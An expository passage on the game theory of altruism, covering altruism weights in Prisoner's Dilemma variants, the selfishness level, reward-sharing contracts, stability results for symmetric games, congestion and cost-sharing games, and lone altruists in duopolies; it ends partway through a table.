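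At that weight, the players could do better by tossing a coin to decide which of them cooperates. Each would average 2.5 points, and neither would want to deviate after seeing the result, since both one-sided outcomes are equilibria. So moderate altruism helps both players here only if they can fairly share the role of sole cooperator. A player who always had that role would be better off in a selfish pair.

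### When the loss is larger: both or neither

If the payoffs are instead 4, 3, 2 and 0, the temptation is 1 and the loss from being exploited is 2. A player needs a weight of 1/3 to cooperate with a cooperator and a weight of 1 to cooperate with a defector. At any weight between 1/3 and 1, each player wants to do the same as the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

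Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls a game with these incentives an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if he is assured that the other will. By the same calculation as before, a player with weight $a$ cooperates if he thinks the other will do so with probability at least $2(1-a)/(1+a)$. This threshold is 86% at a weight of 0.4, 67% at 0.5 and 22% at 0.8.

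The middle range is much less risky here than in the first game. Both players get 3 if they reach mutual cooperation and 2 if they stay at mutual defection, the same as selfish players. In the randomised equilibrium each averages $2+p^2$, which is also above 2. No equilibrium leaves either player worse off than in a selfish pair, although a player who wrongly expects cooperation will still get 0 when the other defects. (Hashidate's formula for games of this kind has players cooperating at low weights and defecting at high ones. That can't be right, since at $a=0$ defecting is best whatever the other player does.)

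The order of the thresholds also depends on how players value their points. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, consider players who care about the logarithm of each payoff, so that going from 1 to 2 matters as much as going from 2 to 4. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if

$$a \ge \frac{\log T-\log R}{\log R-\log S}.$$

Logarithms require positive payoffs, so this example adds 1 to each payoff in the standard game, giving 6, 4, 2 and 1. Without logarithms, the thresholds are still 2/3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 1/4 for cooperating with a defector. With logarithms, cooperating with a cooperator takes a weight of only 0.29, because defecting would cut the other player's payoff to a quarter while raising one's own by half. Cooperating with a defector takes 0.63, because it halves one's own already small payoff.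 Moderate altruists, who would have split into a cooperator and a defector, now either both cooperate or both defect. But the logarithmic thresholds depend on the number added to the payoffs. Adding 10 instead of 1 raises the threshold for mutual cooperation from 0.29 to 0.55.

### Giving at a cost

The two thresholds coincide if cooperating always has the same cost and the same benefit. Suppose each player can pay $c$ to give the other $b$. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and both formulas reduce to

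$$a \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, with relatedness in place of the weight $a$. A favour that lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3 requires a weight of 1/3. This threshold is the same whatever the other player does, so two identical players with identical weights either both give or both keep.

Equal concern for each other may not make both players better off if one can help more than the other. Suppose each can give up 1 unit of payoff to make a gift, but player 1's gift is worth 3 to player 2, while player 2's gift is worth only 1.2 to player 1. Both put a weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff. Player 1 values the effect of his gift at 1.5, which is more than the 1 he gives up, so he gives. Player 2 values the effect of his at only 0.6, so he doesn't. Compared with a selfish pair, player 1 ends up 1 worse off and player 2 ends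 up 3 better off.

If both gave, player 1 would be 0.2 better off and player 2 would be 2 better off. But player 2 gives only if his weight is at least 1/1.2, or 0.83. At every common weight between 0.33 and 0.83, only player 1 gives, so altruism leaves player 1 worse off and player 2 better off. Player 1 would do better if the common weight were either above or below that range.

In some cases, player 2 would not give at any weight up to 1 on player 1's payoff. If giving up 1 point brought player 1 only 0.9, the gift would lower the total, so even an impartial player 2 would keep his point. Player 1 would go on giving and get nothing back, and this outcome would have the highest total. For everyone to gain from an exchange of gifts, each player's weight must be at least the ratio of what he gives up to what the other player gains, and each must receive more than he gives up.

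A player who puts a weight above 1 on another's payoff may give a gift even when it costs him more than it is worth to the recipient. Suppose two relatives each consider buying the other a present that costs 30 and is worth 20 to the recipient. Each will buy it only if he puts a weight of at least 1.5 on the other's payoff. If both do, each is 10 worse off than if neither had bought a present.

Heckathorn calls this an altruist's dilemma. The payoffs run T > P > R > S, so both players do better if both defect than if both cooperate. Selfish players defect and get P, while his altruists get only R because each cooperates, as the other would prefer. In his own example, which is also about presents, senior members of his family decided that the adults were spending too much on one another at the holidays, so each adult drew one name from a hat and bought a present for that person only.

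### The selfishness level

The same reasoning extends to games with any number of players and actions. Suppose we add α times total welfare to each player's payoff. Apt and Schäfer define a game's selfishness level as the smallest α for which some outcome with the highest total welfare is an equilibrium. They count only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

For each way one player could gain by deviating from the outcome with the highest total, Apt and Schäfer divide the player's gain by the fall in the total. They call this ratio the deviation's appeal factor. The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor, because a weight that deters the most appealing deviation also deters the rest. If several outcomes tie for the highest total, the level comes from the one that is easiest to sustain. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers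 the total from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. Converting with $a = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$ gives 2/3, as before.

These are their results for three families of games, with the equivalent altruism weight.

| Game | Selfishness level α | Altruism weight a |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with n players: each can pay c to give b to every other player | c / (b(n−1) − c) | c / (b(n−1)) |
| Public goods game: contributions are multiplied by m and shared equally among n players (n ≥ m) | (1 − m/n) / (m − 1) | (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) |
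| Traveller's dilemma with bonus B | (B − 1) / 2 | (B − 1) / (B + 1) |

Group size has opposite effects in the first two games. If a cooperator pays $c = 1$ to give $b = 2$ to each other player, the weight needed falls from 0.5 in a pair to 0.06 in a group of ten. In a public goods game where contributions are multiplied by $m = 1.5$, it rises from 0.33 in a pair to 0.63 in a group of ten. Apt and Schäfer describe the first dilemma as becoming less acute as the group grows, which is true of the weight on each person because each act of cooperation reaches more people. The combined weight needed on all the others, $(n-1)a$, is $c/b$ whatever the group size. In the public goods game, contributors in a larger group get back a smaller share of what they put in. Even so, the weight needed never rises above $1/m$, because each unit contributed creates $m$ units for the group.

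In the traveller's dilemma, a weight that meets the selfishness level makes the best outcome an equilibrium but does not rule out worse ones. The two travellers may claim any whole number from 2 to 100. If both claim 100, a traveller who switches to 99 gains B − 1, where B is the bonus, and the other loses B + 1. With a bonus of 2, a weight of 1/3 is therefore enough to stop him. But if both start at the same lower claim, a traveller who raises his alone loses B and the other gains B, so nobody with a weight below 1 would do it. At a weight of 1/3, all 99 pairs of equal claims are therefore equilibria, including the pair at 2 where selfish travellers end up. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to have the highest total, but decided against it because the selfishness level would so often be infinite.

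The selfishness level also doesn't measure how much harm selfishness does. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any ratio of the highest total payoff to the best equilibrium total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is because the formula $(T-R)/(R-S)$ doesn't include P, the payoff from mutual defection. If T is 1.1, R is 1 and S is 0, a weight of 0.1 sustains mutual cooperation whether P is 0.9 or 0.01. P does affect whether players can get stuck in mutual defection. A weight of 0.1 is enough to make a player cooperate with a defector if P is 0.01, but no weight up to 1 is enough if P is 0.9.

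Because the definition refers to the total, a low selfishness level doesn't guarantee that everyone gains either. In one of Apt and Schäfer's examples, two people can share the cost of a facility. Suppose the facility is a taxi that costs 20. The first traveller has to take it, and the second can either split the fare or take a bus for 6. The total cost is lowest if they share. A selfish second traveller takes the bus, which saves him 4 and costs the first traveller 10. A weight of 0.4 on the first traveller's cost is enough to keep him in the taxi, but he then pays 10 instead of 6.

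### Why an infinite level can still leave room for gains

Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is infinite for Cournot competition, the game the two firms were playing. Yet a weight of 0.2 gave those firms 44% of the available gain. The two results are compatible because the selfishness level measures what it takes to reach the highest total exactly.

The firms' joint profit is highest when each makes 3 units and earns 18. If firm 1 makes $\varepsilon$ more units, its profit rises by $3\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$ and its rival's falls by $3\varepsilon$. For firm 1 to have no reason to do this, it must put a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon/3$ on its rival's profit.

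| Extra output | Firm's gain | Rival's loss | Weight needed to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.967 |
| 0.01 | 0.0299 | 0.0300 | 0.997 |

At any weight below 1, firms still deviate from the joint optimum, but not far. The flatness argument applies here too, because a small selfish move near the optimum costs the pair almost nothing. With a weight of 0.8, each firm makes 3.16 units and earns 17.95.

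An infinite selfishness level means only that the players can't reach the highest total exactly unless they are fully impartial, because no finite α corresponds to a weight of 1 on others' payoffs.

An infinite selfishness level doesn't show how close partially altruistic players can get to the highest total payoff. Cournot and Bertrand competition both have one, but partial altruism achieves nothing in Bertrand competition. Suppose two sellers charge the same price above cost and split the profit. If one undercuts the other very slightly, he takes the other's half. His gain is almost exactly his rival's loss, so he undercuts if he puts any weight below 1 on his rival's profit, and the price falls to cost just as it does between selfish sellers. For future work, Apt and Schäfer suggest a more informative measure, plotting how far the best equilibrium falls short of the highest total at each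 value of α. This gap would close gradually for the Cournot firms but would not narrow for the Bertrand sellers until they were fully impartial.

### Sharing rewards instead of caring

Players who don't care about each other can create similar incentives with a contract to share rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a game's symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share $s$ of their own rewards that all players can keep while cooperation is each player's best action whatever the others do.

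In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators still have 3 each after the transfers, because each gives as much as he receives. A player who defects on a cooperator keeps $5s$ and receives nothing, because the cooperator's payoff is 0. He does at least as well by cooperating if $3 \ge 5s$, or $s \le 0.6$. Against a defector, a cooperator receives $5(1-s)$, compared with 1 from mutual defection, so he does at least as well by cooperating if $s \le 0.8$. The self-interest level is 0.6, the largest $s$ that meets both conditions. Keeping 60% and giving away 40% corresponds to an altruism weight of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

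The contract has a clear advantage over altruism if the players keep somewhat too much. At a share of 0.7, one player cooperates and the other defects, as they would with the equivalent altruism weight of 0.43. But the transfers leave the cooperator with 1.5 and the defector with 3.5, so both do better than the selfish pair. The cooperator can't end up with less than 1, because under the contract he still tries to earn as much as he can, and he could always get 1 by defecting.

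Requiring cooperation to be best against every action is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's test, which only requires it to be an equilibrium. The difference is large in games where players want to match each other. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other player gets 3. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium for selfish players, so the selfishness level is zero. But a selfish player who expects the other to defect will defect too. For cooperation to be best whatever the other player does, each player must put a weight of at least 0.5 on the other's payoff.

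| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Weight that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium | Weight that makes cooperation best in every case | Largest share each can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 4, 1, 0 (Stag Hunt) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

For games too large to write out in a table, researchers have to estimate the level by training learning agents.

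In larger groups, dividing the transfers equally can make players give away more than necessary. Willis and colleagues describe a ring of players in which each can defect and gain 1 for himself or cooperate and give 3 to one particular neighbour. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player's stake in that neighbour's reward must be at least a third of his stake in his own. If everyone shares equally with everyone else, each player in a group of three can keep 60% of his own reward. In a group of ten he can keep only 25%, because most of what he gives away goes to players who don't affect his reward. If each player gives a share only to the person whose choice affects him, everyone can keep 75% in a ring of any size.

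Equal sharing fails altogether when the best outcome requires identical players to do different things. In another game from Willis and colleagues, three players get 2 each if all cooperate and nothing if all defect. If exactly one defects, he gets 4 and the others get 1.5 each, for the highest total, 7. A rule that treats all three alike can't determine who should defect, so Willis and colleagues use a contract that names the defector in advance. He keeps 3/11 of his reward and splits the rest between the two cooperators, who each keep 3/11 of their own reward and pass the rest to each other. He ends up with 1.09, and the cooperators get 2.95 each.

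## When does shared altruism leave everyone worse off?

Altruism can fail because it is too weak to change anything, or because one player can help more than the other. But it can also leave identical players who care equally about each other with less than selfish players would get. This can happen when the players are at an unstable equilibrium, or when concern for the others stops each player from leaving a bad equilibrium.

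### Why stability matters

Milchtaich studies symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Suppose everyone plays strategy $y$, and then players switch one at a time to a nearby strategy $x$. Each switch changes the switching player's utility, which includes his concern for others. Strategy $y$ is stable if these changes are negative on average for every nearby $x$, and definitely unstable if they are positive on average for every nearby $x$. An equilibrium requires only that the first player to switch doesn't gain.

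Suppose all players' altruism weights rise together and their equilibrium strategy shifts continuously. Milchtaich proved that every player's material payoff rises if the equilibria along the way are stable, and falls if they are definitely unstable.

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see with two players. Write $g(x,y)$ for the material payoff of a player who plays $x$ against $y$. If two players with altruism weight $a$ switch from $y$ to $x$ one after the other, their two changes in utility add up to

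$$(1+a)\,G + (1-a)\,H, \qquad G = g(x,x)-g(y,y), \quad H = g(x,y)-g(y,x).$$

$G$ is each player's material gain if both switch, and $H$ is how much more $x$ earns than $y$ when they meet. Dividing by $1-a$ gives $kG+H$, where $k=(1+a)/(1-a)$ increases with $a$.

Let $y$ be a stable equilibrium strategy at one weight, and $x$ one at a slightly higher weight, where $k$ has risen to $k'$. Because $y$ is stable at the lower weight, switching from $y$ to $x$ lowers utility on average, so $kG+H<0$. Because $x$ is stable at the higher weight, switching back also lowers utility on average, so $k'G+H>0$. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives $(k'-k)G>0$, so $G$ is positive and both players earn more at $x$. If both strategies are definitely unstable, both inequalities reverse and $G$ is negative.

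This argument holds only for small steps, because stability concerns nearby strategies. Milchtaich adds up the steps and extends the argument to any number of players.

### Two firms with two equilibria

A graph shows the same result for two firms choosing how much to produce. It plots a firm's best response on the vertical axis against its rival's output on the horizontal axis, and a symmetric equilibrium is where this reaction curve crosses the 45-degree line. The equilibrium is stable if the curve is flatter than the line at that point, because when both firms raise output by one unit, each firm's best response rises by less than one unit and both have a reason to cut back. If the curve is steeper than the line, each firm's best response rises by more than one unit, and the firms move further from the equilibrium.

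Altruism lowers the whole curve, because a firm that cares about its rival produces less, whatever the rival produces. Where the curve is flatter than the line, this moves the crossing point down the line, so both firms produce less and earn more. Where the curve is steeper, the crossing point moves up instead, and both produce more and earn less.

In Milchtaich's example, the firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of

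$$P(Q) = \big[(Q+0.4)\ln(Q+1.4)\big]^{-3/2},$$

where $Q$ is their total output. There are two equilibria when the altruism weight is close to zero.

| Altruism weight | Output of each, stable | Profit of each, stable | Output of each, unstable | Profit of each, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.159 | 3.89 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.187 | 5.19 | 0.038 |

A weight of only 0.01 raises profits by 18% at the stable equilibrium and lowers them by about a quarter at the unstable one.

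But firms at the unstable equilibrium would probably gain from becoming slightly altruistic. Suppose both are making 3.89 units when their altruism weight rises to 0.01. The unstable equilibrium rises to 5.19, but each firm now does best by making slightly less than 3.89, and even less once its rival cuts back. If they keep responding to each other, they end up at the stable equilibrium, where each makes 1.06 units and earns 0.187. The lower profit at 5.19 matters only if something keeps the firms at the unstable equilibrium.

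Milchtaich also shows that such losses cannot occur in a symmetric duopoly if total revenue is a concave function of total output. The earlier duopoly meets this condition because its demand line is straight.

### Public goods and tipping points

The direction can also reverse when people pay for something they all share. In another of Milchtaich's examples, a very large population contributes to a public good. Each player contributes between 0 and 1, and everyone receives $\varphi(y)$, where $y$ is the average contribution. Each player puts a weight $r$ on what contributions add to the public good and $1-r$ on his own material payoff. Contributing one more unit costs him $1-r$ and is worth $r\varphi'(y)$ to him, so he is willing to contribute an intermediate amount only if

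$$\varphi'(y) = \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

When $r$ rises from 0.25 to 0.3, the marginal product that satisfies this equation falls from 3 to 2.33. With diminishing returns, the marginal product is lower when people contribute more, so the equilibrium contribution rises. With increasing returns, it is lower when people contribute less, so the equilibrium contribution falls. The table shows one production function of each kind.

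| Production function | Contribution, r = 0.25 | Contribution, r = 0.3 | Payoff, r = 0.25 | Payoff, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5y − 2y² (diminishing returns) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.78 |
| y + 2y² (increasing returns) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

With increasing returns, the intermediate equilibrium is a tipping point. At $r=0.25$, everyone wants to contribute everything if the average contribution is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Raising concern to $r=0.3$ lowers the tipping point to 0.33. A population that starts with an average contribution of 0.4 would fall to zero at $r=0.25$, and everyone would get 0. At $r=0.3$, it would rise to full contribution, and everyone would get 2. The payoff at the tipping point falls because people are now willing to contribute when others contribute less.

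### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes

In both of these examples, players could choose any amount. Milchtaich's third example applies the theorem to a game with three actions, in which players change their probabilities of choosing each one. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

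At any altruism weight from 0 up to 0.5, the only equilibrium has both players randomising between all three actions. Each player's average material payoff is

$$\frac{30(1-a)^2+3a}{73(1-a)^2+3a},$$

which rises from 0.411 at $a=0$ to about 0.437 at $a=0.4$.

If we reverse the sign of every number in the table, the equilibrium strategies stay the same, but the average payoff now falls from −0.411 to about −0.437. In the original game, two players who choose different actions get a total of 3, 1 or 1, and two who match get nothing. When both drift towards the same mix of actions, they match more often, which gives each a reason to move back. The equilibrium is stable only if the three totals also aren't too unequal. With the signs reversed, matching is better than choosing differently, so a drift reinforces itself.

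### A contest in which altruism always helps

In some games, no unstable equilibrium exists. In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) study two lobbyists competing for a prize worth 1. A lobbyist who spends $x$ when the rival spends $y$ wins with probability $x/(x+y)$, and neither gets their money back.

When a lobbyist with altruism weight $a$ wins, he gains 1 but counts his rival's loss as $a$, so he acts like a selfish lobbyist competing for a prize of $1-a$. He may also care about his rival's spending, but this doesn't affect his choice because he can't control it. If spending costs 1 per unit, each lobbyist spends $(1-a)/4$ and still wins half the time, so his average payoff is $(1+a)/4$. It rises from 0.25 at $a=0$ to 0.375 at $a=0.5$ and 0.5 at $a=1$.

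Altruism helps here, unlike in a purely zero-sum game, because only the prize is zero-sum, and the lobbyists' spending is a loss to both.

Milchtaich and Zahojay also let the two sides have different costs, and prove under mild conditions that altruism makes both spend less and raises their total payoff. If each side's cost per unit is constant, each side gains. For example, a lobbyist who pays three times as much per unit as his rival wins a quarter of the time at any altruism weight below 1, and both spend less as altruism rises. The result also holds in a symmetric version where the lobbyists aren't sure which of two politicians will make the decision.

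### Cases the theorem doesn't cover

Some equilibria are neither stable nor definitely unstable, because moving towards some nearby strategies raises average utility and moving towards others lowers it. Altruism can then raise or lower payoffs. Milchtaich gives a game with four actions in which the equilibrium payoff falls as the altruism weight increases to 0.584, then rises.

In another version of rock-paper-scissors with such an equilibrium, the average payoff falls from 0.069 for selfish players to 0.038 at a weight of 0.4. Milchtaich points out that a population starting with any mix of the three actions converges to this equilibrium under the replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory in which actions spread if they do better than average. Mutual altruism therefore makes everyone worse off at an equilibrium that the population would reach.

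The theorem is also weaker when players have different roles. Milchtaich handles these games by imagining that players are assigned to roles at random, then applying the theorem to the resulting symmetric game. This guarantees a gain only in the average over roles, which means in total welfare. A player who always has the same role can still lose, like the one who gave the more valuable gift and got nothing back. The stability condition is also so strict that this version never applies to two-player games with a finite number of actions. (The printed theorem has "increasing" and "decreasing" the wrong way round, but its proof and Milchtaich's slides for *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* have them right.)

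### When only some players are altruists

So far, everyone's altruism has risen together. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) instead study a large population in which some players are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. Each player cooperates or defects, and his payoff depends on the share $u$ of the population that cooperates. They call it altruistic perversity when the lowest average payoff at any equilibrium of this mixed population is below the highest average payoff at any equilibrium of an all-selfish one.

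They prove that it can happen only if the average payoff is a convex function of $u$, meaning that each increase in cooperation adds more to the average than the one before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this requires $R+P>S+T$, or equivalently $P-S>T-R$, which is the case in which moderate altruists want to match each other.

Their example has payoffs of T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1. The population's average payoff is

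$$W(u) = 20-17u+18u^2 .$$

If everyone is selfish, all players defect and get 20 each. A full altruist acts to raise the average payoff. If $u$ is the share of players who cooperate, the slope of the average payoff is $36u-17$, so he cooperates when this is positive and defects when it is negative. At $u=17/36$, or about 47%, the slope is zero and altruists are willing to do either. This is an equilibrium if altruists make up at least 47% of the population. The average payoff is lowest there, at 15.99, which is 20% less than when everyone is selfish.

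This equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more than 47% of the population cooperates, the slope becomes positive and all the altruists want to cooperate, while if slightly fewer do, they all want to defect. This fits another of Milchtaich's results: when everyone is fully altruistic, an outcome where total welfare is at a minimum is definitely unstable. An all-altruist population that drifted away from this equilibrium would end up with everyone defecting and getting 20 or everyone cooperating and getting 21, neither of which is worse than the selfish outcome.

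In a mixed population, though, drifting away from the unstable equilibrium may not end the harm. Suppose 60% are altruists and cooperation drifts above 47%. All the altruists then cooperate, while the selfish players keep defecting. Cooperators average 13, defectors average 21.2, and the overall average is 16.28. This outcome is stable because altruists keep cooperating to avoid lowering the average, and selfish players still do better by defecting. Hill and colleagues list this equilibrium but emphasise the one at 47% because it has the lowest average payoff. When all the altruists cooperate, the average stays below 20 until they make up about 94% of the population.

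Instability therefore reconciles the two results only when everyone is an altruist. Milchtaich's theorem assumes that all players have the same weight, so the stable outcome at 60% doesn't contradict it. In that outcome the selfish players gain 1.2 each while the altruists lose 7, so not everyone is worse off.

Altruists can also lose without helping anyone. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) studies traffic that mixes selfish drivers with fully altruistic ones, such as self-driving cars programmed to reduce congestion. His worst cases have three parallel roads, not all of which are open to every driver.

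Suppose half of all drivers can take a slow road or a main road, and the other half can take the main road or a side road. The slow road always takes 19 minutes and the side road 10. The main road takes $20u$ minutes if a share $u$ of all drivers uses it. If everyone is selfish, the first group takes the main road and the second takes the side road, so every trip takes 10 minutes.

If the first group becomes altruistic, each of its drivers sees that his trip on the main road takes 10 minutes and adds 10 minutes in total to other people's trips, so he takes the 19-minute road instead. Selfish drivers from the side road fill the space the altruists leave until the main road takes 10 minutes again. The altruists now spend 19 minutes, the selfish drivers still spend 10, and the average is 14.5.

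Brown proves that in series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side, altruists can raise total travel time to at most 1.5 times the all-selfish level if delays rise linearly with traffic, with or without a fixed minimum. The worst case occurs when half the drivers are altruists, and the possible harm shrinks to nothing as their share approaches 0% or 100%. The possible harm is greater when delays rise more steeply. If they rise with the square of traffic, total travel time can reach twice the all-selfish level.

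Selfish drivers can bring the total to 4/3 of the lowest possible. The ratio of 1.5 is higher, so adding altruists can do more harm than selfishness does. Brown also notes that altruists never raise the total on parallel roads that everyone can use. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) ask which conditions guarantee this on more complicated networks.

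When a small group includes both full altruists and selfish players, they may never settle on fixed choices. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) shows that there may be no equilibrium in which nobody randomises, even when all players have the same options and each uses only one resource.

### When altruists won't leave a bad equilibrium

Shared altruism can also create a stable but bad equilibrium. Chen and colleagues give an example in which three drivers each choose between a short route and a long one. In one version, each trip costs 2.5 if all three take their short routes and 7 if all three take their long routes, which overlap.

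Suppose all three drivers are on their long routes. If one driver switches to his short route alone, he still meets traffic from the others, so his cost falls only from 7 to 6.5, and his switch adds 1 to another driver's cost. A selfish driver switches to save the 0.5. The second driver then saves 3 by switching, and the third saves 5.5. Each driver now has a cost of 2.5, and this outcome is the only equilibrium for selfish drivers if nobody randomises.

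A driver with an altruism weight above 0.5 won't switch first, because he cares more about adding 1 to someone else's cost than about saving 0.5 himself. If all three drivers have such a weight, they can get stuck at a cost of 7 each. Any one of them switching alone would raise the total cost, but if they all switched, it would fall from 21 to 7.5.

Milchtaich's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only how a single equilibrium changes as the weight rises. The selfish drivers' equilibrium stays the same, and altruists can still reach it. The bad outcome is a separate equilibrium that appears only when the weight reaches 0.5. Above that weight, any driver who switched alone would be strictly worse off by his own preferences, so small disturbances wouldn't move the group out of this equilibrium.

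The same thing can happen in a cost-sharing game, where everyone who uses a facility pays an equal share of its cost. Suppose ten people can use a facility that costs 1 or one that costs 20, and all of them are using the expensive one, so each pays 2. If one person switches to the cheaper one, he pays 1, but the other nine together pay 2 more than before. Selfish people would switch anyway, until everyone used the cheaper facility and paid 0.1. A person who gives others' costs a weight of 0.5 or more may stay, because switching saves him 1 but costs the others 2. The group can then keep paying 20 instead of 1.

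Altruism makes it easier to leave a bad equilibrium when leaving also helps the others. Suppose two people each have a job to run on one of two machines. The first machine takes 1 minute per job and returns all its jobs together when the last one is done. The second always takes 2.3 minutes. Two selfish people both use the first machine and wait 2 minutes each. If one moves to the second, he waits 0.3 minutes longer and the other waits 1 minute less, so anyone who gives the other's wait a weight above 0.3 would move.

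In some games, altruism makes no difference to the worst case. Chen and colleagues describe two players who can cover two sites, where the total payoff is the number of sites covered. Player 1 covers either site and always gets 1. Player 2 either covers site 1 or stays out, and he gets 1 only if he covers site 1 while player 1 covers site 2. If player 1 covers site 1 and player 2 stays out, neither can change his own payoff or the total by moving alone, so they can stay at a total of 1 however altruistic they are. They could reach 2 by moving together.

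### How bad the worst equilibrium can get

Chen and colleagues measure these effects by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost. For each class of games, they look for the highest ratio any game in the class can produce. Some of the results come from earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues. In linear congestion games, the delay on each road or machine grows linearly with the number of players using it. In the simplest scheduling games, each player also uses only one machine and can choose any of them. Utility games are a general class that includes the game with two sites. Their ratio is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff at the worst equilibrium.

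| Class of games | Worst ratio at weight a | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | (5+4a) / (2+a) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, n players | n / (1−a) | n | 2n | no limit |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Simplest scheduling games | 4 / (3+a) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

The three drivers reach the worst possible ratio for a weight of 0.5, which is 7/2.5 = 2.8. The ten people sharing a bill also reach their worst possible ratio, which is 20. In cost sharing, the ratio has no upper limit at full altruism. A person who switches to the cheap facility while the others stay at the expensive one always adds the cheap one's price to the total, so a full altruist would stay however much the expensive facility cost.

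The scheduling results apply only if no player randomises. If there are as many identical machines as players, and each player picks a machine uniformly at random, no player can help himself or the others by switching. Chen and colleagues show that this remains an equilibrium at every altruism weight, with a ratio that approaches 2 as the number of machines grows.

For the other three classes, Chen and colleagues prove that the bounds also apply to the average cost or payoff over many rounds when players learn from experience, even if they never reach an equilibrium. It is enough that, in the long run, no player would have done noticeably better by his own preferences if he had stuck to one action throughout.

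Altruism tends to improve the best equilibrium, even though it can make the worst one worse. The outcome with the lowest total cost fails to be an equilibrium only if some player can gain by leaving it. Leaving it can't lower the total, so a player who cares more about the others has less reason to do so. Chen and colleagues prove that in linear congestion games, the best equilibrium has a total cost of at most $2/(1+a)$ times the minimum. This limit falls from 2 for selfish players ($a=0$) to 1 for full altruists ($a=1$). In cost sharing with ten players, the limit falls from about 2.9 to 1.

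These ratios all compare totals, not individual outcomes. In the three-driver and shared-bill examples, the players are in equivalent positions, and altruism can make all of them worse off. In the scheduling example, altruism lowers the total waiting time from 4 minutes to 3.3, but the person who moves waits longer than he would have in a selfish pair.

The worst ratio can also come from a different game at each weight, so Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, examines what happens when the weight rises in a single game. When each player must send all their traffic along one route, the total cost at equilibrium can rise, as it may for the three drivers. But if players can divide their traffic between routes and delays are linear, Milchtaich proves that greater altruism never raises the total cost at equilibrium. The same is true when there are very many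 drivers who share the same weight and each have a negligible effect.

Milchtaich illustrates this with three players on a similar network who can divide their traffic. When they are selfish, each sends a tenth of his traffic along the long route, and the total cost is 9.69. As their altruism weight rises, they move this traffic to the short routes. At a weight of 1/3 they have moved all of it, and the total cost reaches its minimum of 9. The three players are in equivalent positions, so each one's cost falls from 3.23 to 3.

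## Does a lone altruist lose?

A player who cares about a selfish player can end up worse or better off than if he were selfish too, depending on how the other player reacts to him. In both games below, one player has an altruism weight of 0.2, the other is selfish, and each knows the other's preferences. They play only once, so the altruist can't protect himself by retaliating later.

### The same altruist in two games

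The first game is the earlier duopoly with linear demand, where a firm that makes $x$ units while its rival makes $y$ earns $x(12-y-x)$. Two selfish firms make 4 units each and earn 16 each. If one of them is an altruist, it cuts its output to 3.43, and the selfish firm's best response is to expand to 4.29. Their total profit rises from 32 to 33.1, but the altruist's profit falls to 14.7 while the selfish firm's rises to 18.4.

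In the second game, two partners work on a joint project, and each one's effort makes the other's more productive. A partner who puts in $x$ while the other puts in $y$ gets $x(12+0.5y-x)$. Two selfish partners put in 8 and get 64 each. If one partner is an altruist, he puts in 8.43, and the selfish partner's best response is to put in 8.11. The altruist gets 64.3 and the selfish partner 65.7, so both gain even though only one is altruistic.

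The firms' outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, the other's best response is to produce less. The partners' efforts are strategic complements, since each partner's best response to more effort from the other is to work harder too.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) separates the payoff a player loses directly by caring about others from what the opponent's reaction adds or takes away. In the duopoly, cutting output to 3.43 would lower the altruist's profit by only 0.33 if its rival stayed at 4, but the rival expands, which lowers that profit by another 0.98. On the project, the altruist's extra effort lowers his payoff by 0.19, but his partner's response raises it by 0.46.

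When the weight is small, the other player's reaction always determines whether the altruist gains or loses, because the reaction has a first-order effect on his payoff, while his direct loss is second-order, as with any small concession. In a symmetric game, each player helps the other by moving in the same direction. The altruist moves in that direction, and with complements the other player follows, which helps the altruist. With substitutes, the other player moves the opposite way, which hurts the altruist.

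The altruist's direct loss matters more at larger weights. The table shows material payoffs when one player has the weight in the left column and the other is selfish.

| Weight of one player | Duopoly: that player | Duopoly: selfish rival | Project: that player | Project: selfish partner |
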